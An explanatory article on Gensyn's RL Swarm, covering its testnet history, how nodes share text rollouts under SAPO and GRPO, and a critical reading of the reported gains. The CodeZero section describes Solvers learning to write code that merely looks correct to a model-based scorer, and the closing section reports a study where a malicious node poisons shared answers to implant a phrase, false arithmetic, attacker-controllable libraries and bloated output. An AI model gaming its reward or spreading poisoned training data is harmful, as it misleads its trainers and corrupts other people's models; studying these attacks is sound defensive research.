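# Gensyn's RL Swarm: reinforcement-learning post-training across internet-connected machines

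## What is RL Swarm, and what was it for on the Gensyn testnet?

RL Swarm is open-source software for training language models, mostly small ones, by reinforcement learning on many separate machines that communicate over the internet. Gensyn released it in early 2025. Ben Fielding and Harry Grieve founded the company in 2020 to build infrastructure for decentralized machine learning. Participants ran RL Swarm on their own laptops or on graphics processors (GPUs) in the cloud. Each machine trained its own model while exchanging written answers with other machines doing the same. A swarm is the group of machines connected in one training run, and a node is one machine together with the model it trains. Nodes send each other only text, not their models. By May 2026 Gensyn had stopped running swarms, though the code is still public.

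The idea behind RL Swarm predates Gensyn. Wilser (2025), in *Ben Fielding*, an interview for the news site CoinDesk, traces it to 2015, when Fielding was a PhD student at Northumbria University and wanted to study groups of models that learn from one another. He had one machine under his desk, while Google had thousands of GPUs for similar research. Ten years later, he illustrated Gensyn's central claim for RL Swarm with a MacBook that joins a swarm for an hour and then leaves. Its owner gets a better model, and the other models in the swarm improve too.

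### Reinforcement learning, and why it suits scattered machines

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers train it further on far less data so that it can follow instructions or work through a math problem. RL Swarm does only post-training. Each node starts from a model that someone else has pre-trained, typically one of Alibaba's small Qwen models.

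Reinforcement learning is one way to do post-training. The model produces an answer, the answer gets a score (the reward), and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy and write it as π_θ(y | x), the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, where θ stands for the model's weights. Training changes these numbers to raise the average reward r(x, y) over the questions in the dataset and the answers that the policy generates.

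People can supply the reward by rating answers, but that is slow and expensive. For some tasks a program can score the answers instead, and its score is called a verifiable reward. Take the question "A baker fills 12 trays with 15 rolls each and burns 20 rolls. How many are left?" The program gives 1 if 160 appears where the prompt asks for the final answer, and 0 otherwise. The first version of RL Swarm used rewards of this kind. According to Gensyn's announcement post, *RL Swarm*, nodes worked on GSM8K, a dataset of school-level math problems, and fixed rules checked the format and correctness of each response.

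A model gives different answers to the same question on different tries, and training uses this variation. The model generates a set of answers to a question, say eight, called a rollout. If three of them reach the correct answer, 160, the update makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. Fielding's point of comparison was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason.

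The work has two parts, generating answers and updating weights, and generation is easier to divide among machines on a slow network. It takes much of the computing time because the model writes each answer one piece of a word at a time, but the answers don't depend on each other, so machines can generate them without communicating. Machines that train a single shared model must keep its weights in agreement, and at two bytes per weight, even a model with half a billion weights takes up about a gigabyte. An answer of a few hundred words takes up a few kilobytes. Gensyn's design avoids exchanging weights by having each node update its own model and share answers. With a verifiable reward, a node can also run the checking program on an answer it receives, so it doesn't have to trust the sender's score.

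### Releases in 2025

The first release used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. Each node ran a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters that answered math questions, criticised other nodes' answers and then revised its own. The release did not use a blockchain. In Wilser's interview, published on 2 April 2025, Fielding said this release was "a few weeks" old and that the Gensyn testnet, the company's trial blockchain network, had only just followed. Gensyn's *Overview* of the testnet dates the network's launch to March 2025.

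Gensyn's testnet page records a new swarm on 30 April 2025, with a harder dataset and models of up to 72 billion parameters. On 25 June, Gensyn replaced the software underneath RL Swarm with GenRL, its own reinforcement-learning library, which brought in more than 100 ready-made kinds of task from an open-source collection called Reasoning Gym. Gensyn later switched from math and logic to programming, replacing Reasoning Gym with a coding environment called CodeZero. Gensyn's *How It Works* dates this change to 12 November 2025. Fixed rules had previously checked the answers to determine the reward, but now a second language model, which did not itself train, predicted whether a node's code was correct.

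Gensyn's *CodeZero* describes RL Swarm as the application people join, CodeZero as one environment inside it, and GenRL as the framework such environments run on.

### The testnet and "Phase 0"

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers. Each keeps a copy and checks new entries, so no single operator can secretly change past records. Ethereum is a large public blockchain that also runs small programs, called smart contracts, and stores their results. Recording every transaction directly on Ethereum is slow and expensive, so developers build rollups, which are separate chains that process transactions themselves and post compressed batches of them to Ethereum. A testnet is a trial version of such a network. Its tokens have no value, so bugs don't cost anyone money. Transactions on the corresponding mainnet carry real value.

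Gensyn's testnet was a custom Ethereum rollup for machine learning. The company planned to open it in phases, ending with the mainnet, and defined the first, Phase 0, as tracking participation in RL Swarm. *RL Swarm (Paused)*, Gensyn's documentation page for the software, calls RL Swarm the "foundation of Phase 0". The testnet needed machine-learning activity to record, and in March 2025 RL Swarm was what Gensyn had to offer the public.

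Fielding told Wilser that Gensyn's infrastructure had three components: execution, so that any device can run the same computation; communication between devices; and verification that a device has done what its owner claims. He described RL Swarm as an example of the communication component and called it "a somewhat hacky demo". The testnet at first added identity, so that a participant could leave a swarm, return weeks later and still count as the same participant, without Gensyn keeping a list of participants on its own server. Payments were to come later.

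### What joining involved

According to the code repository for Gensyn's *RL Swarm*, a participant downloaded the code and ran it on a computer with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or one of five supported NVIDIA GPUs, from the RTX 3090 gaming card to the H100 used in data centers. The software chose a model sized to suit the hardware, unless the participant named one.

A browser window then opened for the participant to log in by email or through a service such as Google. Alchemy, a company that sells blockchain services, provided this login. It created an Ethereum account for the participant, consisting of a public and a private key, and stored both keys. Cryptocurrency holders often guard their private key personally, since whoever has it controls the account. Having Alchemy store it made joining much easier, but it also meant relying on a central company for access to a decentralized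 network. According to Alchemy's undated case study, *Gensyn builds the world's first decentralized AI network*, participants also needed no wallet software, and the network paid their transaction fees.

Setup also produced a file called swarm.pem, which held the node's identity, separate from its owner's. The software used the Alchemy account to register this identity on the chain, which tied the node to the owner's email address. If the owner kept the file but logged in with another address, the node had no working identity on the chain. An owner who lost the file had to start a new node. One address could have any number of nodes, each with its own file. Each node also had an animal name, which stayed with the file if the owner moved it to a new machine.

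Training began once the node had registered. A smart contract tracked the current round, and machines that fell behind skipped ahead to it. Participants earned points, and a public leaderboard ranked them. The points also gave Gensyn a way to encourage software updates. When CodeZero arrived, nodes could continue the older math and logic tasks, but they earned no more points until their owners installed the new version.

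During setup, the software also offered entry to an experimental prediction market, in which nodes' models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem. Evidence was released in steps, and models could bet again after each one. Correct bets paid more if they were placed earlier. Judge, a separate Gensyn application for evaluating the output of AI models, settled the result. Participants could decline to join, but pressing Enter at the prompt meant yes, so a count of nodes in this market would include many whose owners accepted the default without considering it.

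### What the chain recorded

Gensyn's documentation describes each participant's contributions as "logged and verifiable". The claim that they were logged is better supported than the claim that they were verifiable. The chain recorded that a node had registered, which account it belonged to, and that it had submitted votes over successive rounds. A signed entry proves that the holder of a key sent a particular message at a particular time. It does not prove that the participant's machine trained a model between messages, that it followed the software's training procedure, or that the model improved. The code was open, so a participant could change it. Gensyn also mentions that nodes could log their updated weights to the testnet, but a model's weights don't show how it was trained.

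Fielding raised this problem with Wilser: two MacBooks can exchange data, but neither owner can tell whether the other machine really did the computation. Someone could repeat the work and compare results, but Gensyn's developer documentation, *Welcome*, explains why the results may not match. GPUs split a calculation among many processors, the order of operations varies, and small rounding differences grow until two kinds of GPU produce different outputs from the same model and input. Gensyn has built software that forces identical results, and it applied this approach to evaluating model outputs when it released Judge on 27 August 2025. The instructions for joining RL Swarm, by contrast, include no requirement to prove that training took place.

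### Activity figures and the token sale

The best-known figures for the testnet come from a press release advertising the sale of the network's token, which the Gensyn Foundation began on 15 December 2025. In it, Gensyn (2025) reported more than 2 million AI models trained, 165,000 users and 90 million transactions. These figures count activity and do not measure the quality of any model. They also cover the whole testnet, which by then had other applications besides RL Swarm, including BlockAssist, an assistant that learned from people playing Minecraft.

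Two million models among 165,000 users is about twelve each, which is unsurprising when one email address could run many nodes. A listing on Hugging Face, the site where participants could publish their models, shows a single user with swarm models under at least five animal names, one of which appears on two different base models. The release also gives a rate of 575,000 transactions a day. The total of 90 million transactions averages only 310,000 to 350,000 a day over the eight and a half to nine and a half months since launch, so the higher figure presumably describes a busier, more recent period. A running node also produced transactions without anybody touching it. Alchemy's case study mentions 43,600 monthly active wallets and 10.7 million signature requests, or roughly eight per wallet per day. That wallet count seems to date from around May 2025, so it can't be compared directly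 with the 165,000 users of December, but a total of everyone who ever signed up is larger than the number active in a given month.

Some participants may also have run nodes for financial reasons. Verified testnet users received priority in the token sale and bonus tokens. The size of the bonus depended on how much a person bid and, more heavily, on how much they had participated in the testnet. Gensyn published these terms in December, after most of the activity had taken place. But blockchain projects have often rewarded early users with tokens, and participants who saw their points accumulate on a leaderboard could well have expected something similar. That expectation would have given them a reason to keep nodes running, and to run several, whatever they thought of collaborative reinforcement learning. The published totals don't separate these participants from people who came for the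 research, so they are weak evidence of demand for training models in a swarm.

### Delphi, the mainnet and the pause

Four days before the token sale, Gensyn put a new product, Delphi, on the testnet. The first version, announced on 11 December (Gensyn, 2025), let users buy stakes in AI models competing on benchmarks and rewarded those who backed the winner. Gensyn has since marked the original post, *Introducing Delphi*, as out of date, because Delphi became a broader platform where people create markets on any topic and trade on the outcome.

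Gensyn launched this version of Delphi on 22 April 2026 (Gensyn, 2026). The company calls it an information market, defined in its launch post as a venue where people trade on the value of what they know. The company insists there that these are not prediction markets, although its own documentation uses that term for Delphi. Delphi is distinctive in how it settles markets. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026), a market's creator chooses an AI model in advance, the model's weights are then fixed, and anyone can rerun its reasoning to check the verdict. Delphi thus uses the work on identical results across different hardware to settle bets.

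Accounts differ on whether the mainnet opened that same day. The Block reported that Fielding expected it "in the coming weeks", and neither Gensyn's press release nor its launch post mentions it. But Delphi's X account posted on 22 April that the product was live on the Gensyn mainnet, according to a copy of the post in Digital Money Box's *Gensyn Mainnet Goes Live as Delphi AI Markets Launch*. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* gives the same date. Because the X post is Gensyn's own statement, 22 April 2026 is the better-supported date. The Block may have spoken to Fielding before the launch.

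The end of the official swarms is harder to date. The Hugging Face listing shows swarm models updated as late as 5 January 2026, which suggests that swarms may still have been running then, though owners can update a model page at any time. By 2 May 2026 the repository opened with a notice that no official swarms were running, although the same page still describes CodeZero as active further down. Gensyn has given neither a date nor a reason for the pause, and no post listed on its blog in September 2026 discusses it. For BlockAssist and its sister product CodeAssist, the company did give a reason, which was that it was concentrating on Delphi. A plausible guess is that the same reason applies to RL Swarm.

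As of November 2026, Gensyn lists RL Swarm under "Testnet Archive (Legacy)", among products it no longer actively maintains. Anyone can still download the code and start a swarm, and Gensyn directs visitors to swarms that other people run.

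## How does a node learn from other nodes?

Nodes in RL Swarm learned from one another only through text. In the first release, a node's model read other models' answers before revising its own, so those answers were part of the question, the x in π_θ(y | x). In later versions, a node trained on other models' answers as though its own model had written them, so those answers took the place of y. This can teach a model solutions it would almost never have found alone, but it breaks the training method's assumption that the model wrote the answers it trains on.

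### Answer, critique, revise

In the first release, every node worked through each GSM8K math problem in three stages. Each node's model first solved the problem alone, writing out its reasoning and answer in a fixed format. It then read its peers' answers and wrote feedback on them. Finally, it voted for the answer it predicted the majority would prefer and wrote a final, revised answer.

Suppose one model forgets the burnt rolls in the baker's problem and answers 180. A peer may point out the omission in the second stage, and by the third stage the model can compare its answer with others, which makes the correct answer, 160, much easier to reach. Training then makes this kind of correction more likely next time. But choosing and repairing answers is a slightly different skill from solving a problem without peers, so progress in this game may not fully carry over to a model working alone.

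A node's total reward was a weighted sum of several fixed checks on format and correctness. One of them, the "consensus correctness reward", required the model's choice of best answer to be both properly formatted and mathematically correct. A model that agreed with a mistaken majority therefore earned nothing from that check.

Nodes exchanged messages through Hivemind, an open-source library for machine learning over the internet. Hivemind's gossip system lets machines pass messages to one another, so no central server has to relay them all. To join, a new node needed the public address of only one node already in the swarm. Gensyn also ran a coordinator node as an entry point, so the early swarms relied on the company to connect new nodes. Gensyn later offered a swarm with harder problems, which came from the DAPO-Math 17K dataset.

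### A round in GenRL

GenRL, the library that replaced this code in June 2025, lets a developer define a different game, with its own data, stages and rewards. Gensyn's *Introducing RL Swarm’s new backend* describes four components. The DataManager supplies the questions, and the RewardManager contains the rules for scoring answers. The Trainer generates answers and updates the model's weights. The GameManager moves data between these components and the other nodes. The published package, Gensyn's *GenRL*, adds a CommunicationManager, which can use Hivemind or PyTorch's tools for distributed training. It also adds an optional component that coordinates nodes through smart contracts.

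A round begins when the DataManager sets up the questions. The Trainer then generates rollouts for the first stage. The GameManager adds them to the game state, a running record of the round, and sends them to the swarm. Any later stages work the same way. After the last stage, the RewardManager scores the results and the Trainer updates the weights. A developer can also have the Trainer update the weights after every stage.

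Machines in a swarm differ enormously in speed, and GenRL does not make the fast ones wait. If a node starts training in round 100 and finishes when the others have reached round 102, it skips round 101 and joins round 102. Gensyn's reason is that a node is more valuable to the swarm in the active round, where most of the other nodes are exchanging answers to new questions.

Gensyn also assigned larger models to more powerful GPUs to try to keep everybody advancing at a similar rate. Even so, it advised MacBook owners who saw no progress to check again in 20 minutes. Memory was the other constraint. Training needs far more memory than running a model, because the machine must also store a gradient for each weight and the optimizer's running averages. For machines without a supported GPU, Gensyn asked for 16 gigabytes in an early version of the software and later doubled this to 32.

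According to Gensyn's *Releases*, a version from October 2025 let a node that hit an error during a round continue with only its own data.

### SAPO, step by step

Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, describe the algorithm that Gensyn tested on this software, Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization (SAPO). It needs no critiques and no votes. In each round, a node does the following:

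1. It draws a batch of questions from its dataset. Each question has a known solution, and a program can check answers against it.
2. Its model generates a rollout of L answers to each question. Gensyn's controlled experiments used L = 8.
3. It broadcasts some or all of the questions to the swarm, each with its solution, the rollout and a description of how to check answers.
4. It builds a training set from I of its own rollouts (local rollouts) and J rollouts that other nodes broadcast (external rollouts).
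5. It scores every answer in the training set with its own reward program.
6. It updates its own model's weights, then starts the next round.

With J = 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning on one machine. In the controlled experiments, I + J was always 8, so a node with I = 4 and J = 4 generated 32 answers per round and trained on 64. Importing half the answers saves a good deal of work, but the node must still run the imported text through its own model before learning from it.

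In step 4, each node chooses which rollouts to use. In the controlled experiments, nodes discarded external rollouts they could not learn from (the next part explains how they identified these) and picked at random from the rest. Nodes in the public swarm picked at random without discarding any. Step 5 protects a node against false scores but not against a false solution, because the sender also supplies the solution.

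The questions came from Reasoning Gym, a set of programs that generate practically unlimited new problems at adjustable difficulty (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025). Gensyn used nine kinds of problem, including simplifying fractions and working out calendar dates. Nodes could draw new questions independently instead of dividing up a fixed dataset.

SAPO does not specify how step 6 adjusts the weights. Gensyn's *SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL* calls SAPO a "meta-algorithm" because it can use any policy-gradient method, meaning any method that makes answers more or less likely according to their rewards. Participants also don't have to train a model. In principle a person could write answers and broadcast them, though Amico and colleagues did not try this.

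### How scores become updates

Gensyn's nodes used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If the L answers in a rollout have rewards r_1 to r_L, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_L)) / sd(r_1, …, r_L)

where sd is the standard deviation. The update makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. PPO, an older method, usually trains a second network to predict the reward that a model should expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory, a useful property on a laptop.

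Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other results work out as follows:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
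| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success has a strong effect, but a model that fails all eight attempts learns nothing, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) This often happens to small models facing hard questions, and more attempts help only if one of them eventually succeeds. External rollouts can also help. If another node got 2 of 8 right on a question of the same kind, the failing node can import that group, give the two right answers an advantage of +1.73 each, and become more likely to write solutions like them.

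As the bottom row of the table shows, a model that solves a question every time also produces a group with zero advantage, and a node using the filter from the controlled experiments discards that group. The model's eight correct solutions might help a weaker model, but they have no effect because SAPO scores each imported rollout only against its own group. On any given question, the useful rollouts therefore come from models that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

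Amico and colleagues at first gave a separate reward for correct formatting, but removed it because nodes picked up the expected format from each other almost immediately. This probably happened because the checker gave a reward of 1 only to answers it could parse. The answers with positive advantages were therefore also well formatted, and any node that imported them trained on the format along with the solution.

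### The cost of borrowed answers

Policy-gradient methods assume that the answers come from the model being trained. They estimate the average of A × ∇ log π_θ(y | x) over answers y sampled from that model, where ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make y more likely. External rollouts skew this average because they come from other models, which produce answers with different frequencies.

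A standard correction is to multiply each answer's contribution by an importance weight, π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x), where π_θ is the receiver's policy and μ is the sender's. *A-3PO*, by Li, Wu and Shen, treats this weight as the correction for stale data in asynchronous training, where answers may come from an older version of the same model. For example, if the sender writes a certain solution once in 10 attempts and the receiver would write it once in 10,000, the importance weight is 0.001, and the solution barely affects the receiver.

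SAPO omits this correction. A node re-encodes imported text and treats it as its own model's output "regardless of how unlikely" that text is, as Amico and colleagues put it. The broadcast doesn't include the sender's probabilities, so the receiver couldn't calculate the weight anyway. In the invented case, SAPO counts the solution a thousand times more heavily than it would with the correction.

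Much of SAPO's appeal depends on leaving out the proper weight. With that weight, a node would learn almost nothing from solutions very different from those it usually produces, and those are the ones worth learning from. But the update no longer estimates how to raise the node's own average reward, so it isn't guaranteed to raise it. For right answers, the update is closer to imitation, and the node copies them more strongly when they were rare in the sender's group. Part of the update also goes toward discouraging wrong answers that the node's own model might never have given.

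GRPO limits the size of each update through a method called clipping. In Gensyn's experiments, a token (a piece of text, often part of a word) no longer pushed the update further in that direction once its probability had fallen more than 20% or risen more than 28% from its previous value. Clipping doesn't correct for the answer having come from another node, because it compares the token's new probability with the receiving node's own earlier one. The experiments also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, since training was more efficient without it.

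How much this matters should depend on how similar the models are. The eight nodes in the controlled experiments all began as the same Qwen model with half a billion parameters, so at the start each node's answers would have been ones the others could plausibly have generated. The problem is harder in a swarm with many kinds of model.

### Small messages, many models

Sending text takes little bandwidth. For example, if a node imports four rollouts of eight answers, each 500 tokens long, at roughly 4 bytes per token, the 32 answers take up 32 × 500 × 4 = 64,000 bytes, or about 64 kilobytes. The weights of a half-billion-parameter model take up about 1 gigabyte, more than 15,000 times as much.

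This calculation counts only the answers that the node uses. A node that filters the pool before choosing must receive more answers than it needs. If 1,000 nodes each broadcast four such rollouts and a node collects them all, it downloads about 64 megabytes per round. That is still far less than a set of weights, but the difference shrinks as the swarm grows unless nodes fetch only a sample.

Sharing answers as text also lets nodes run different models. Two models can process each other's answers even if they split words into tokens differently or have different numbers of weights. A swarm can therefore include both a laptop running a small model and a data-center GPU running a large one.

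Each node keeps its own weights and no step averages them, so a swarm of 1,000 nodes ends with 1,000 separate models. Even nodes that start with identical weights diverge, because they draw different questions and import different rollouts. Anyone who wanted the best model would have to test them to find it. Prime Intellect and others have instead used scattered machines to train one model.

### CodeZero: rewards from a model's judgement

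CodeZero kept the exchange of rollouts and the GRPO update but changed where the questions and rewards came from. Gensyn gave models three roles. Proposers write programming problems with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Solvers write the code, share their attempts and train. Evaluators, whose weights are frozen, score the attempts. Participants ran only Solvers.

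Proposers set problems at five levels of difficulty and adjust the level based on how often Solvers succeed. When Solvers need other problems, they can use two existing datasets: MBPP, which has basic Python exercises, and CodeContests, which has problems from programming competitions.

The Evaluator reads a solution and estimates whether it would pass its tests. It doesn't run the solution, because code from strangers' models could damage the node owner's computer unless the node carefully isolated every program. Gensyn combines the Evaluator's estimate with checks on the code's validity, format and fit to the problem to produce a single score.

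Gensyn's documentation is inconsistent about whether nodes ran the code. Its overview of how RL Swarm works says that CodeZero scores tasks with "model-based or execution-based reward functions", which would mean that some did.

However, the more specific accounts, the CodeZero announcement and the environment's own page, both describe scoring without execution. In the same overview, Gensyn also describes the RewardManager as using frozen evaluators. CodeZero therefore almost certainly used model-based scoring, and the mention of execution probably refers to what GenRL would allow.

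Gensyn's code repository and the documentation also give different model sizes. The repository lists a Solver with 0.5 billion parameters and an Evaluator with 1.5 billion, both from the Qwen 2.5 Coder family. In the documentation, Solvers can be either size, and Proposers and Evaluators use a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters. The repository is the better guide to what participants ran because it accompanied the software they installed.

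Either way, the reward is no longer verifiable in the earlier sense. Gensyn's *Legacy Environments* describes the Reasoning Gym tasks as verifiable by symbolic checks, whereas an Evaluator makes a prediction, and a small model can easily miss a bug. For example, a sorting function that crashes on an empty list may look correct. If the Evaluator keeps rewarding such code, Solvers learn to write code that looks correct, and Proposers that rely on those scores will raise the difficulty even though the Solvers have not improved.

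GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the differences between scores. Suppose none of eight solutions works, seven score 0.30, and one scores 0.32 for tidier formatting. The tidier one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer of the eight.

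## Do models learn better in the swarm, and can bad participants spoil it?

When Gensyn released RL Swarm, it claimed that models learn faster in a swarm than alone, and that they answer unseen test questions better after fewer training steps. Its announcement post illustrated the claim with plots of one node's total reward, consensus correctness reward, training loss and answer length. None of the plots shows a model training alone. Such a model would normally improve on GSM8K too, so the plots can't show how much the node's peers helped. Gensyn pointed readers to a separate report for the reasons behind the claimed speed-up.

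### Eight models, with and without sharing

In a comparison published in September 2025, Amico and colleagues trained eight identical Qwen2.5 models, each on its own GPU, for 2,000 rounds on nine kinds of Reasoning Gym problem. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, with partial credit in a few edge cases. Only the mix of local and external rollouts changed between runs.

| Local / external rollouts | Total reward | Change from no sharing |
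|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 561.79 | – |
| 6 / 2 | 854.43 | +52.1% |
| 4 / 4 | 1,093.31 | +94.6% |
| 2 / 6 | 945.87 | +68.4% |

All three sharing runs beat the baseline by a wide margin, and an even split did best. The "94%" that Gensyn quotes for SAPO comes from this result.

### What the 94% measures

The totals add up the rewards that all eight nodes earned during training. A node can raise its total by learning sooner, even if it ends up no better than a node that learned later. The totals therefore reflect both learning speed and final ability, and don't fully support Amico and colleagues' conclusion that sharing "nearly doubles performance". They did not test the finished models on a separate benchmark, but Reasoning Gym continually generates new problems, so the nodes could not have earned these rewards by memorizing answers. The totals are reasonable evidence about these nine kinds of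 problem, but little evidence about any others.

In absolute terms, the rewards were probably low. Eight nodes ran for 2,000 rounds, or 16,000 node-rounds, so the average reward per node per round was 0.068 in the best run and 0.035 in the baseline. If a round's reward is the average score of a node's answers, the models got about 7% of their answers right with sharing and 3.5% without, averaged over the whole run. If the reward is the sum of those scores, the success rates were even lower.

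Nodes that shared could discard external rollouts with zero advantage, while the baseline nodes had to train on everything they generated. This difference is especially important when success rates are low. Suppose a model gets 3.5% of its answers right and all questions are equally hard. It then fails all eight attempts at a question about 75% of the time (0.965⁸ ≈ 0.75), so only about two of its eight rollouts are useful for training. A node with four local and four external rollouts would have about five useful ones, one of its own and four from its peers. Part of the gain may therefore come from selecting better training data, regardless of which node generated it. A fairer baseline would let a lone node generate extra rollouts and discard the useless ones, though this would take more compute.

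It is also unclear whether the totals count only a node's own answers. If they include imported answers, the filter would have raised the totals directly by removing rollouts in which every answer was wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, the run with the most imported rollouts would probably have come first.

The experiment was easier than a real swarm in other ways. All the nodes started from the same model, and they communicated through NCCL, NVIDIA's software for linking GPUs, which developers normally use inside a data center. No machine went offline partway through a round. Amico and colleagues give a single total for each setting, and the range around each averaged curve runs from the lowest to the highest of the eight nodes, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if they repeated the run.

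A node in the 4/4 run earned far more reward than a baseline node, even though it generated half as many answers. Amico and colleagues do not report training times, so it is unknown how much time generating fewer answers saved.

### Why heavy borrowing backfired

The run with six external rollouts reached peaks as high as the 4/4 run, but its average reward swung up and down, while the baseline's was much steadier. Amico and colleagues describe this as steep learning followed by forgetting. They suggest that a node that has become good at a task can get worse by training on answers from weaker nodes, and that the quality of the shared pool falls when every node takes many rollouts but contributes few.

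The rough numbers above fit the idea of a depleted pool. In the 2/6 run, a node's seven peers broadcast 14 rollouts each round. If three quarters were useless, only three or four would remain for a node that needed six, and all eight nodes would be learning from nearly the same few examples. In the 4/4 run, the peers broadcast 28, which would leave about seven for a node that needed four. But Amico and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate these causes, or to rule out a third, which is that SAPO treats other models' answers as the node's own.

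### Volunteers' nodes

Amico and colleagues also collected data from a public swarm in which thousands of volunteers trained various models on their own hardware. To measure progress, Gensyn ran a service called an evaluation judge that tested nodes between rounds. When a node requested a test, the judge sent it a random question from the same nine kinds of problem. The node's model answered once, and the judge scored the answer with Reasoning Gym's checking program. These scores measure ability better than the laboratory totals because Gensyn chose the questions and each score reflected a single attempt by one model.

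After about 175 "normalized" rounds, Qwen2.5 nodes with half a billion parameters did significantly better in the swarm than training alone. Amico and colleagues normalized the rounds to adjust for how many each node had taken part in, since volunteers came, went and restarted their machines. For Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, they found similar performance in and out of the swarm. Gensyn describes this result more favorably in its blog summary, as "marginal gains" for stronger models.

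Amico and colleagues think Qwen3 may not have benefited because nodes in the public swarm did not filter out useless rollouts, and that better filtering might help stronger models too. This is plausible, but Qwen2.5 nodes improved without filtering. A simpler possibility is that Qwen3 was already better than most of its peers and had less to learn from them. Amico and colleagues also say that the method works best for "mid-capacity" models, but two models that differ in size by only a fifth are weak evidence for this.

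A more basic weakness of the comparison is that nobody randomly assigned nodes to the swarm or to solo training. Owners who trained alone may have had different hardware, settings or patience, and the nodes that lasted 175 rounds were presumably the ones on reliable machines. The judge also received only the text of an answer, so it could not confirm which model had written it. The result for Qwen2.5 is encouraging but weaker evidence than a small randomized trial would have been.

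Both experiments used math and logic problems. Gensyn does not appear to have published learning results for CodeZero, so it is unknown whether nodes got better at programming.

### When the models differ

No independent group seems to have repeated the SAPO experiment. But three studies from 2026 tested its main assumption, that a model can learn from another model's answers as if they were its own, and all three found problems with it.

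The most direct test came partly from Gensyn. In *F-TIS*, Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models together on GSM8K, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. When each model treated the other's answers as its own, an approach they attribute to SAPO, both did significantly worse than when trained alone.

They then restored the importance weight that SAPO leaves out, but capped it at 2 so that no token could dominate an update. They also ignored wrong answers that the receiving model would have been very unlikely to write. Training a model to avoid such answers often shifts probability to other unlikely text, until the model starts to write gibberish. Ignoring these answers brought both models close to their solo results, even without the importance weight.

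With both changes, sharing no longer did harm. After a slower start, the pair ended up about as accurate on GSM8K, the task they trained on, as models trained alone. On MATH-500, a set of math problems that neither model had trained on, the smaller model rose from 40.6% to 47% and the larger one fell from 57.5% to 54%. In most of Blagoev and colleagues' pairs, the weaker model gained and the stronger one tended to lose, which resembles the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in the volunteers' swarm. The exception was a 3-billion-parameter coding model that rose from 47.8% to 59% after training with a smaller coding model.

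Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result outside Gensyn in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*. They averaged scores over seven math benchmarks for two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models scored 46.7% and 57.8% when trained alone, but 42.5% and 52.6% when they shared answers without correction. Sharing with a method that adjusts for differences in ability and writing habits raised the scores to 49.3% and 60.1%. In another pair of models, uncorrected sharing left both scoring lower than before any training.

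A different remedy is to share less. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of sharing between two Qwen models. Pooling all their answers lowered average accuracy and hurt the weaker model more. Giving a model one correct solution, only after it had failed every attempt at that question, worked better. This keeps the most attractive part of SAPO, help for a node that is stuck, and drops most of the rest. With this method, both models matched or beat solo training at nearly every checkpoint, though Liu and colleagues ran each setup only once.

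These setups differ from SAPO's. Liu and colleagues, for example, scored answers from both models against a common average, whereas a SAPO node scores the answers in each rollout only against one another. The three studies don't contradict the result for eight identical models, but they make it doubtful that the result carries over to a swarm of mixed models, which is what Gensyn built RL Swarm for.

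Correcting for the differences would also complicate the system. A sender would have to include the probability of each token, which would roughly double the size of a message, though it would still be small. A harder problem is that models from different families split words into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be matched token by token. Liu and colleagues had to build a separate layer of software to match them approximately.

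In the original experiment, Amico and colleagues used their optimizer's default learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and all three of the 2026 studies set it a thousand times lower, at 0.000001. The larger steps can by themselves make training unstable. They may have contributed to the swings in the 2/6 run, and perhaps to the baseline's low total. A rerun with smaller steps would be an easy way to check.

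### Poisoned answers

The nodes discussed so far were honest, if sometimes unhelpful, but a participant in an open swarm could also send answers designed to teach other people's models bad habits. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, November 2025) tested this. Ersoy worked at Gensyn, Chen at the Université de Neuchâtel, and Blagoev at both. In the main experiments, four nodes, one of them malicious, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters on math or coding problems.

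They tried to teach the three honest models four different habits, and repeated each experiment five times:

- **An irrelevant phrase:** almost all of the honest models' answers contained it after about 40 rounds of training.
- **False arithmetic:** the models learned that 2 and 2 make 5, with a success rate of around 90%.
- **Untrusted code:** more than half of the honest models' programs loaded a software library that an attacker could control.
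- **Needlessly long answers:** the length of the models' answers more than doubled, which would make them more expensive to run.

The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer. When each node chose its own questions, as in RL Swarm, the false arithmetic spread almost as well with fewer malicious participants.

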